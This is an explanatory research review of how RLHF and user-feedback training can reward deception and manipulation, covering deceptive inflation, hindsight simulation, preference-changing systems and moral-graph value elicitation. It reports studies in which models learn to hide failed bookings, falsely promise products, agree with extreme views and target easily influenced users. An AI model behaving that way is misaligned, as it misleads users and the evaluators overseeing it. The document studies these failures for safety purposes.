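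Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better because people overestimate it more. Evaluators who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy does worse work to convince them that it is performing well. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An agent might likewise fill the log with details nobody wants because the evaluator is suspicious when the log leaves something out.

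They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that training picks looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. That requires a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It doesn't depend on intentions, so an agent can count as deceptive without any plan to deceive.

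One response is to infer the reward in a way that accounts for what the evaluator couldn't see. In four small simulations where standard RLHF learned the wrong behavior, this method found the best policy in three, once by luck. It requires knowing what evaluators believe when they read a log, which nobody knows for a realistic task. Sometimes the comparisons also lack the necessary information. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can reveal that the evaluator would object to that setting.

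### One score for people who disagree

Even if every rater is well informed and sees everything, a single reward model still has to give each reply one score when people want opposite things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. They would each lose 1 unit of value if the chatbot mentioned the grant, while the other 20% would each gain 10 units.

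People prefer the reply without the grant 80% of the time, so the reward model scores it log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher. Training then pushes the chatbot to leave the grant out for everyone. Including it would have been better on average, since 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but the comparisons don't record how strongly each person prefers a reply.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, the average chance that a reply beats each of the others. With more than two replies, this ranking can differ from majority rule.

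- 60% of people rank them short answer, explanation, lecture.
- 40% of people rank them explanation, lecture, short answer.

People prefer the short answer to each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. They prefer the explanation to the short answer 40% of the time and to the lecture every time, so it averages 70%. The explanation therefore gets the highest score, even though most people like the short answer best.

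That may be a reasonable compromise, because the explanation is nobody's last choice. But the majority could make the short answer win by falsely claiming to prefer the lecture to the explanation, which would lower the explanation's average to 40%. Raters who care about the result therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The paper's remedy is to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as who was rating, affects the answer. The researchers tried this on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict, and favoring replies whose lowest predicted scores were still good made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful replies when prompts were manipulative. However, detecting disagreement doesn't settle whose preference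 should count. In the grant example, it would be simpler to ask students whether they need financial aid.

### Judging advice after its consequences

Several of these failures occur because people rate a reply before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton (2025) propose simulating what happens next before asking for the rating. They describe a shopping assistant that can see every product's features while the customer can't. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution will be pleased to hear that one is available. If the customer rates the conversation immediately, the assistant gets a higher rating for falsely saying so than for admitting that there isn't one.

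Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, goes like this:

1. The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A separate model simulates the result, such as finding out that the television isn't 8K.
3. The evaluator compares two conversations, knowing how each one turned out.
4. The assistant trains on those comparisons in the usual way.

In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator has to predict the result, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Here the simulator can work out the result without reading the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. Even an inaccurate simulator has this advantage, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

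The researchers had a large language model play the customer, the simulator and the evaluator during training, then tested the resulting assistants on 200 people. Each person had a set requirement and rated the assistant before and after learning whether the purchase met it. In the table, a purchase that fails the requirement is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and the cheapest suitable product is worth 1.

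| Feedback used in training | Rating before (out of 5) | Rating after (out of 5) | Value of the decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the result, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have missed the difference. The test favored the method because the researchers assigned each person a single requirement that was easy to check. Hindsight also doesn't solve the problem of pooling judgments from people who disagree, and a policy can still overoptimize a reward model trained on hindsight ratings.

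A more serious objection is that the method brings back rewards based on outcomes. In MONA's loan experiment, the hack returned when approval was based on what followed a summary, even though a frozen model made the loan decision. The simulated customer plays the same role as that frozen model. If the simulator reveals a television's resolution but not that it breaks after a year, training will favor whatever wording sells fragile 8K televisions. And in the study with real people, participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so that kind of hindsight wouldn't penalize an assistant for talking customers out of a good purchase.

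For a single purchase, there is a good defense of the assistant, because it can affect the result only through the customer's choice, and a choice that turns out well is what the customer wanted. This defense is weaker for an agent that acts over many steps and can change what the evaluator will later see. Liang and colleagues say that long, complicated tasks would need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

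The two methods conflict because they are meant to prevent different failures. MONA withholds results so that an agent isn't rewarded for a hack its overseer failed to foresee, while hindsight simulation reveals them so that an assistant isn't rewarded for a promise it doesn't keep. A developer could reveal some results and withhold others. Showing the evaluator whether the television met the customer's requirement seems fairly safe, but showing a coding agent's score on tests that the agent can edit would not be.

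## When a system changes the preferences it is scored on

Simulated hindsight works in the television example because the customer wants the same thing before and after the purchase. Suppose the assistant instead persuades the customer that resolution doesn't matter. The customer buys an ordinary television, enjoys it, and rates the assistant highly even after learning how the purchase turned out. The reward has risen because the customer's preferences changed. The rating is the same whether the assistant gave good advice (many people can't see the difference that 8K makes) or used a sales trick.

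In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the first request.

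### A reward function that can change

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed function to score everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states", where a state θ covers everything about the person that affects their judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that taking action a in situation s, with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′. Since T depends on a, an action can change the cognitive state of the person who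 does the scoring as well as the world.

The system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition covers teaching as well as manipulation. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an assistant that someone talks to all day, and the paper acknowledges this.

Sometimes one policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, and developers can use it. Otherwise, they have to decide which standards to apply.

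### One example scored three ways

Suppose an app is planning two months of videos for a user, filling half an hour of each day with either the usual football clips or a new series. A month of the new series changes the user's tastes, but a month of football doesn't. To use invented numbers, a month of football is worth 2 to the user under the original tastes, and a month of the new series is worth −1. Under the changed tastes, football is worth 0 and the new series is worth 6.

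| Tastes used for scoring | Formula | Football both months | New videos both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ R_θ₀ | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Final | Σ R_θ_H | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Moment by moment | Σ R_θ_t | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 + 6 = 5 |

Here θ₀ is the user's state at the start, θ_t the state at the start of month t, and θ_H the state at the end. Plans that mix football and new videos never rank first.

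If the new videos promote a conspiracy theory, scoring by initial tastes gives a sensible result, because the app sticks to football. The other two rules reward the app for turning the user into a believer. Scoring by final tastes is the more permissive of the two, because it also raises the score of the unpleasant first month from −1 to 6.

Now suppose the numbers are the same but the new videos are Spanish lessons, which are dull until the user can follow them and enjoyable after that. A system scored by the user's final or moment-by-moment tastes now teaches the user a new skill, while a system scored by the user's initial tastes never shows the lessons.

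Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example in which an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self scores the first step at −100, and his changed self scores each later step at +100. They note that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence seem desirable, so no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

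Scoring the app on the user's initial tastes can also cause harm. If the user already believes the conspiracy theory when the developers measure their tastes, the new videos score 6 a month from the start. If the user later begins to doubt the theory, the app would score higher by removing those doubts. Measuring again later may not help, because a user who still believes the theory will ask for more of the same videos.

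In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to become a poet, but will hate it if he does. An assistant scored on his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he by then values each further period at −10. Scoring an assistant on initial preferences therefore doesn't remove its incentive to change them.

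### How far ahead the system plans

Moment-by-moment scoring depends heavily on the horizon. Let v be the monthly value of the new videos to the changed user. Over H months, the new videos beat football if

−1 + (H − 1) · v > 2H

With two months, v must be above 5; with three, above 3.5; and with twelve, above about 2.3. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

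Shorter horizons remove some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later reduces the user's trust in the app, so only a system that plans ahead has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A one-step method such as MONA would remove the reward for accepting a bad first month in order to change the user's tastes. It would still reward clickbait, unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the reward for the click.

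### Other choices of whose tastes count

The paper compares eight scoring rules. The table shows how the other five apply to the football app, assuming the outcome would be football if the system did nothing.

| Scoring rule | Result in both stories | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes the user would have had without the system | Football | Can't help users develop better tastes |
| Moment-by-moment tastes, using only plans that leave tastes unaffected | Football | May allow almost nothing |
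| Current tastes, looking one month ahead | Football | Still allows clickbait |
| One set of tastes that developers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Developers must decide what the user should want |
| No possible set of tastes may rate the plan below doing nothing | Football | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule themselves, and add that developers should choose a plan that can't be made better for one set of tastes without making it worse for another. The rule allows some influence. If the early Spanish lessons were worth 2.5 a month to the original user, they would score higher than football under both sets of tastes. But the rule blocks every change that is unpleasant at first, including much education and therapy. If no plan passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

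One could object that θ could be part of the situation, which would turn this into an ordinary problem with one reward function. They reply that someone still has to specify whose judgment applies to each step. The most obvious choice is the person's current judgment, which is the moment-by-moment rule again.

Another objection is that developers should aim for what the person truly wants, corrected for bias and ignorance. That would require either an accurate model of how bias distorts people's feedback or a way to make people fully informed and calm before asking them. The paper argues that neither is available, and doubts that everyone has a single set of true preferences to find. The first point is stronger than the second, which remains disputed. Carroll and colleagues take some hope from the fact that people help friends through changes in their preferences without a theory of how to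 do it.

The paper notes that its model, the DR-MDP, can't directly express preferences about which preferences to have. Such preferences help people judge cases where a system changes what a user wants. A user who signs up for Spanish lessons wants to become someone who enjoys Spanish, while few people want to become conspiracy theorists.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have untouched preferences to protect. They review evidence that people often form preferences while choosing or answering questions. For instance, more people favor a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both give the same information. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before.

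People widely accept some deliberate influence, such as schools teaching fairness or health campaigns discouraging smoking. That is a reason not to forbid influence altogether. But this acceptance doesn't give app developers the same authority, since schools and health agencies usually have to defend their aims in public.

Existing systems follow some of these rules, though perhaps nobody chose them deliberately. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems trained on clicks to moment-by-moment scoring, and RLHF to final scoring, because raters judge a reply after reading it. They stress that these comparisons are simplified. In RLHF, the raters usually aren't the users, and a single reply has little time to change anyone's tastes. Training on users' own ratings over many conversations would come closer to the two-month example.

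### Models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such ratings can teach a model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users who want emotional support, a booking, personal advice or answers to political questions.
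2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. The model trains on both groups.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to hide failed bookings, agree with even extreme political views, and encourage users in choices that would harm them. The researchers found similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

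At first, every simulated user rewarded this behavior. That is unrealistic for emotional support, where many people value honest advice, so the researchers made most users in that setting reward good advice. Notes in the prompt, similar to a chatbot's memory, described some users as easily influenced and others as independent. Even when only 2% were easily influenced, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while treating the rest appropriately.

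The small share of easily influenced users offers little protection because the model can tell them apart from other users. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and a harmful reply earns 3 points more than a good one from them but 5 points less from anyone else. Giving the harmful reply to everyone would change the average reward by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.84. Giving it only to the easily influenced users would raise the average by 0.06. If fewer users were easily influenced, the gain would be smaller but still positive.

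The model can use any clue that separates the groups to tell them apart. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes mentioned only things related to each user's favorite color, and the model learned the harmful behavior even faster. In another version, the starting information was identical for every user, so the model had to infer the kind of user from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of conversations with other users.

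Two remedies had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed.

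Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were easily influenced. Such tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behavior. A developer can check conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester may not have them.

The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done in training. Training had changed this reasoning even though the reasoning itself hadn't been rewarded. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though it often also showed a willingness to manipulate.

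These experiments used simulated users in settings built to make the problem possible. For example, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the advice setting led to pleasant experiences. Williams and colleagues set out to show that the behavior can emerge, not how common it is. For support from a less extreme setting, they cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead real evaluators.

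The experiment is also weaker evidence about changing preferences than the paper's title might suggest. The paper calls the behavior "feedback gaming", meaning that the model exploits flaws in how users give feedback, and distinguishes it from deeper and more lasting changes to what users value. Only the advice setting resembles the football app, because there the model's first reply affects what the user does, and the user's later ratings reflect the result. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the problem worse.

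### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic, also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.

The researchers define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone toward any of these. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will disempower someone. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

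| Kind of potential | Typical sign | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms doubtful beliefs or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right or who is good | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions or messages | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

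A situation can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. A doctor controls what patients learn about their health and which drugs they can get, so every appointment has some disempowerment potential, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest. Deference and loss of skill also don't always count as disempowerment under this definition. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost anything that matters for living by their values.

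One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". For events this rare, a few false alarms per ten thousand conversations would noticeably change the totals. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

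The paper's headline figure of fewer than one severe case per thousand conversations applies to each kind separately. If the three kinds never overlapped, about one conversation in 700 would have at least one. At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for reality distortion alone would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

The risk was highest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Severe signs of user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and potential was more common among vulnerable users.

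Reality distortion usually came from Claude agreeing with beliefs the user already had, and it often grew as the conversation went on. In the other two kinds, users typically asked Claude to judge someone's character or write a message they could send word for word.

The researchers also looked for signs that potential harm had become actual harm. They found evidence that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it; one summary includes the quote "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret a message later may never return to tell Claude. The researchers found no such cases for value judgments in this sample, but a person could adopt someone else's values without noticing.

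### Why users rate these conversations highly

Claude users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations where it was moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate. Training directly on these ratings could therefore reward behavior that creates this potential.

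Timing may explain part of the difference. The thumbs-up rate across all rated conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, which alone could put their thumbs-up rate up to about 4 points above the overall average. The researchers found the same pattern across subject areas but don't report a comparison within months.

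The rise in flagged conversations is hard to interpret. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models also have fewer basic failures for people to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated sample.

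Users gave ratings well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own. These low ratings may show that people dislike such conversations once they see the consequences, but they also partly follow from the definition, since the signs often include expressions of regret. Users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because most of them still held those beliefs.

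A preference reward model may not repeat the pattern in users' raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Giving it more replies to pick from did not much change how often it picked a disempowering one. The reward model therefore didn't strongly encourage disempowering replies, but it did little to prevent them, even when better replies were available.

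Some of the replies the preference model scored higher look harmless. In one example, a tired user with a report due hasn't eaten by the afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The model gave the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, it predicts that people would choose the first about 73% of the time. The grader classified the first as disempowering, although many people would consider it more helpful. The researchers add that the grader sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

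Examples like this support another explanation that Sharma and colleagues consider, a "robust human desire to defer". People hire accountants and ask friends what to wear, and are often still glad later that they did. In the flagged conversations, users themselves usually asked for the verdicts and scripts. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgment, and Claude as going along instead of redirecting them. If people would still approve of having deferred, the high ratings reflect good service, and a reward that penalized deference would impose the developer's idea of how people should live.

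The regretted messages show that this isn't true for everyone. But the study found these cases from what users said afterward and had no similar way to count satisfied users, so we can't tell from the number of regrets how many people were content to defer. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that handed the decision back.

The data also can't show whether Claude changed what anyone wanted. In DR-MDP terms, each rating comes from the user's state at that moment. The study has no record of the same user's preferences a year earlier, and no comparison with what they would have been without Claude. It therefore can't distinguish someone who has always liked being told what to do from someone who came to like it through months of use.

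Experiments can provide better evidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which Sharma and colleagues cite, found that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others. This is evidence of a change in people's intentions, but not of a lasting change in their values.

Anthropic calls for randomized trials, interviews and studies that follow users over many conversations. Researchers could randomly give people an assistant that decides for them or one that hands decisions back to them, then ask months later which kind they prefer. People given the first kind might prefer it only because they had grown used to it, so researchers would also need to ask everyone before the trial began. If someone's two answers differed, researchers would still have to decide which should count.

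## Rewarding what users endorse after reflection

One option is to count the preferences a person would still approve of after informed, unpressured thought. Researchers call this approval reflective endorsement. For the customer whose assistant talked them out of wanting an 8K television, the reward would depend on whether they still approved of the change after learning how the assistant had persuaded them and having time to think it over.

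### Why current preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four assumptions that most alignment research makes about preferences.

Researchers usually assume that people's choices roughly maximize a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. The standard formula is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

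where P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF. It treats mistakes as random, whereas people also make systematic ones, such as misjudging very small probabilities. It can't separate what people want from how well they choose, either. If β and U both change sign, their product stays the same, and so does every prediction. The same record of choices therefore fits someone who usually gets what they want and someone who wants the opposite and usually gets it wrong. Ruling out the silly reading takes an extra assumption about how people think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention.

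A utility function also ranks every pair of options, but people often don't. Suppose someone can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a rich country with no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not consider the two equally good.

Some theorists accept that people have gaps in their preferences but think a rational agent would maximize expected utility, because such gaps leave it open to exploitation. Suppose the person in the democracy has no preference between it and the rich country, or between the rich country and a slightly worse version of the democracy. They could willingly swap the democracy for the rich country, then swap the rich country for the worse democracy, and end up worse off than they started. But they can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up. If that rule is enough, an agent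 can have gaps in its preferences and still be rational. Utility theory also doesn't specify which goals are worth having.

The remaining two assumptions are about what AI systems should do. One is that an AI serves a person by satisfying their preferences, although these change with what the person learns, whom they spend time with and what they have had to get used to. The other is that an AI serves many people by adding up their preferences. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers favors building it, even though nobody asked them whether that would be fair to the copyright holders.

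Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead holding each system to standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. They suggest that a good general assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants and doesn't pretend to know the best option in a hard choice. It lets people change their values without manipulating them, and may refuse to help them harm others.

This criticism applies only partly to RLHF, because paid raters mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like it. The paper therefore concludes that RLHF already trains models toward role standards, even though researchers describe it as matching preferences. It also accepts a single-number reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving math homework, where people know how to weigh the considerations involved. The criticism matters most for an assistant that works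 with the same person for years.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering records too little. A person may rank A above B because of their values, or because of impulse, social pressure or addiction, and the ordering doesn't show which. Someone who puts career ahead of relationships produces the same ranking whether they are ambitious or afraid of disappointing their parents. Rankings also leave out the reasons behind disagreements. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, this looks like a difference in taste, even though each group has reasons that the other could examine and perhaps accept.

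### Correcting preferences for bias and ignorance

An obvious response is to keep using preferences but correct them. Some economists exclude choices people make in conditions such as addiction. Others "launder" preferences by removing the effects of bias, or ask people which preferences they would like to have. Simulated hindsight also corrects preferences, because evaluators learn what the television was really like before they judge.

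Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. An assistant could estimate what someone would want if they knew more and had thought harder, which accounts for preferences that change through learning. This doesn't help the assistant choose between earlier and later preferences when someone takes up a new way of life or slowly stops minding a bad job, because the later ones may be no better informed.

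Edelman and colleagues object that every correction depends on a theory of value that the preferences themselves don't supply. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which states of mind disqualify a choice. A widow who turns down every invitation may be acting out of a grief that she would want an assistant to see past, or she may have good reason to be alone. Her preference for staying in doesn't show which is true. Choosing which comparisons to ask about also takes a theory, because the possibilities are endless and only someone who already understands integrity would think to test for it by setting honesty against kindness.

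They are right, but some corrections are more doubtful than others. Telling the customer that the television isn't 8K needs hardly any theory, since the customer had already asked for 8K. Corrections depend more on the theory as they move from facts toward what a person ought to care about. The same objection applies to anything that might replace preferences. Edelman and colleagues accept that, and argue that designers should state their theory openly so that people can inspect it.

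### Turning a conversation into a reward

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews one person about a value, such as respect, and uses the interview as a reward model. It works like this:

1. The system sorts recordings of an agent's behavior into groups and shows the person a typical one from each.
2. The person says whether each recording fits the value, and why.
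3. A language model guesses which features the person is judging by and suggests others they might consider.
4. The person responds to the guesses and suggestions. If they have changed their mind, they judge the recordings again.
5. The model predicts the person's verdict on new recordings and asks about the one it is least sure of, until it is sure enough.

It measures how unsure it is by

uncertainty = 1 − | p(fits) − p(doesn't fit) |

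so a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, and a prediction of 0.55 against 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9. The system keeps the whole conversation. To score new behavior, the language model reads the conversation again and gives a reward of 1 if "fits" is more probable and 0 otherwise.

The student with the odd-number proof shows how this differs from a thumbs-up, though the details are invented because Blair and colleagues didn't test chatbots. The student asks for a proof, gets the full proof (Reply B), and clicks thumbs-up. The developer has a record that this student approved of this reply to this prompt. A reward model trained on many such records will score complete proofs higher.

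In the reflective version, the student sees all three replies, approves of A and B because the work is due tomorrow, and rejects the hint, C, because it takes too long. The model guesses that the student cares about finishing quickly, then prompts them to consider whether being able to write such a proof themselves matters. The student remembers next week's exam and revises the verdicts. The full proof is fine tonight, but when there is more time they would like a hint first, and four worked examples are no use. The model still cannot confidently predict the verdict on a reply that gives only the first line, so it requests one, and the student approves of that reply for work due later.

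| New homework problem | Reply | Reward learned from thumbs-up | Predicted approval after the dialogue | Reward from the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due tomorrow | Full proof | high | 0.90 | 1 |
| Due tomorrow | Hint | low | 0.20 | 0 |
| Due next week | Full proof | high | 0.30 | 0 |
| Due next week | Hint | low | 0.85 | 1 |

The dialogue shows that the student's preference depends on the deadline, and it gives a reason. Enough thumbs-up ratings under different deadlines might also reveal this dependence, but only if the student kept the exam in mind while rating. The student thought of the exam only because the model brought up working alone. If the model had asked about getting to bed before midnight instead, the student might have ended up wanting full proofs every time.

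The result is still a single number, so the objections to utility functions also apply to this design. The design changes what the number is based on and limits it to one person and one value.

### Two small experiments

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In one study, 21 participants decided whether an agent picking apples on a grid of four orchards was behaving respectfully toward the other agents. In the other, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. After the dialogue, each participant labeled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers checked how well different models predicted those labels. Guessing would score 50%.

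| Model | Respectful apple picking | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with the person's explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from that person | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

Participants disagreed a lot about respect. They judged it by 12 different features, and only one pair used the same set. This explains why a model trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, and it is good evidence for using personal reward models when a value means different things to different people. Participants agreed more about the car, and pooling their labels worked well there.

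The case for reflection itself is weaker. The dialogue system needed only four to six examples, and the researchers call it more sample-efficient than ordinary training. But the dialogues took an average of 16 minutes in the apple study and 18 in the car study, while 30 labels would take about 8 and 7 minutes at the pace participants labeled scenarios. In the car study, those 30 labels would have produced a model 14 points more accurate than the dialogue did, although the network trained on labels had the advantage of receiving each crash as a list of 26 numbers.

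It is also unclear how much participants reflected. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, judged the examples again. Blair and colleagues report that the method helped even people whose opinions didn't change, which suggests that it mostly got them to explain views they already had. That makes for a better reward model, but it isn't evidence that reflection changed anyone's view.

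Participants labeled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so the 68% measures how well the model predicted people's judgments after they had talked to it. If the model's suggestions changed someone's idea of respect, the labels changed too, and the dialogue then predicted them better.

The language model was GPT-3.5. Current models are far stronger and would probably score higher. The researchers didn't train an agent on this reward, so nobody knows how one would behave. They warn that querying a language model at every training step could be too expensive. An agent would also have many errors to exploit, because the reward model is wrong about a third of the time.

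### Asking which value is wiser

A developer can't determine from a personal reward model how one model should treat everybody. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans to build what they call a moral graph (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). The work began with a grant from OpenAI.

They define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second says anything about what they cherish, so only the second counts as part of a value. The procedure has these steps:

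1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One is from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one about the weapons of the January 6 rioters.
2. They say what ChatGPT should consider, and a GPT-4 chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to.
3. The chatbot writes a "values card" with a title and a list of those things, which the participant can edit. The system merges cards that express the same value.
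4. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the wiser one, for that context only.

Here, value A is "wiser" than value B in some context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A captures what mattered about B or balances it with other concerns. In the homework case, participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, since both aim at a sense of achievement. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

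The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which passes a value's score along its arrows. Suppose arrows run from W to Y, from X to Y, and from Y to Z. Counting incoming arrows puts Y first, with two to Z's one. PageRank puts Z first, about 22% ahead with the usual settings, because Z receives most of Y's score. This is like asking everyone to recommend somebody wiser and following the recommendations. The method assumes that if Y improves on X and Z improves on Y, then Z improves on X, which the researchers checked for only one step.

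The median participant took 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% produced a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an early report on the project, adds that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

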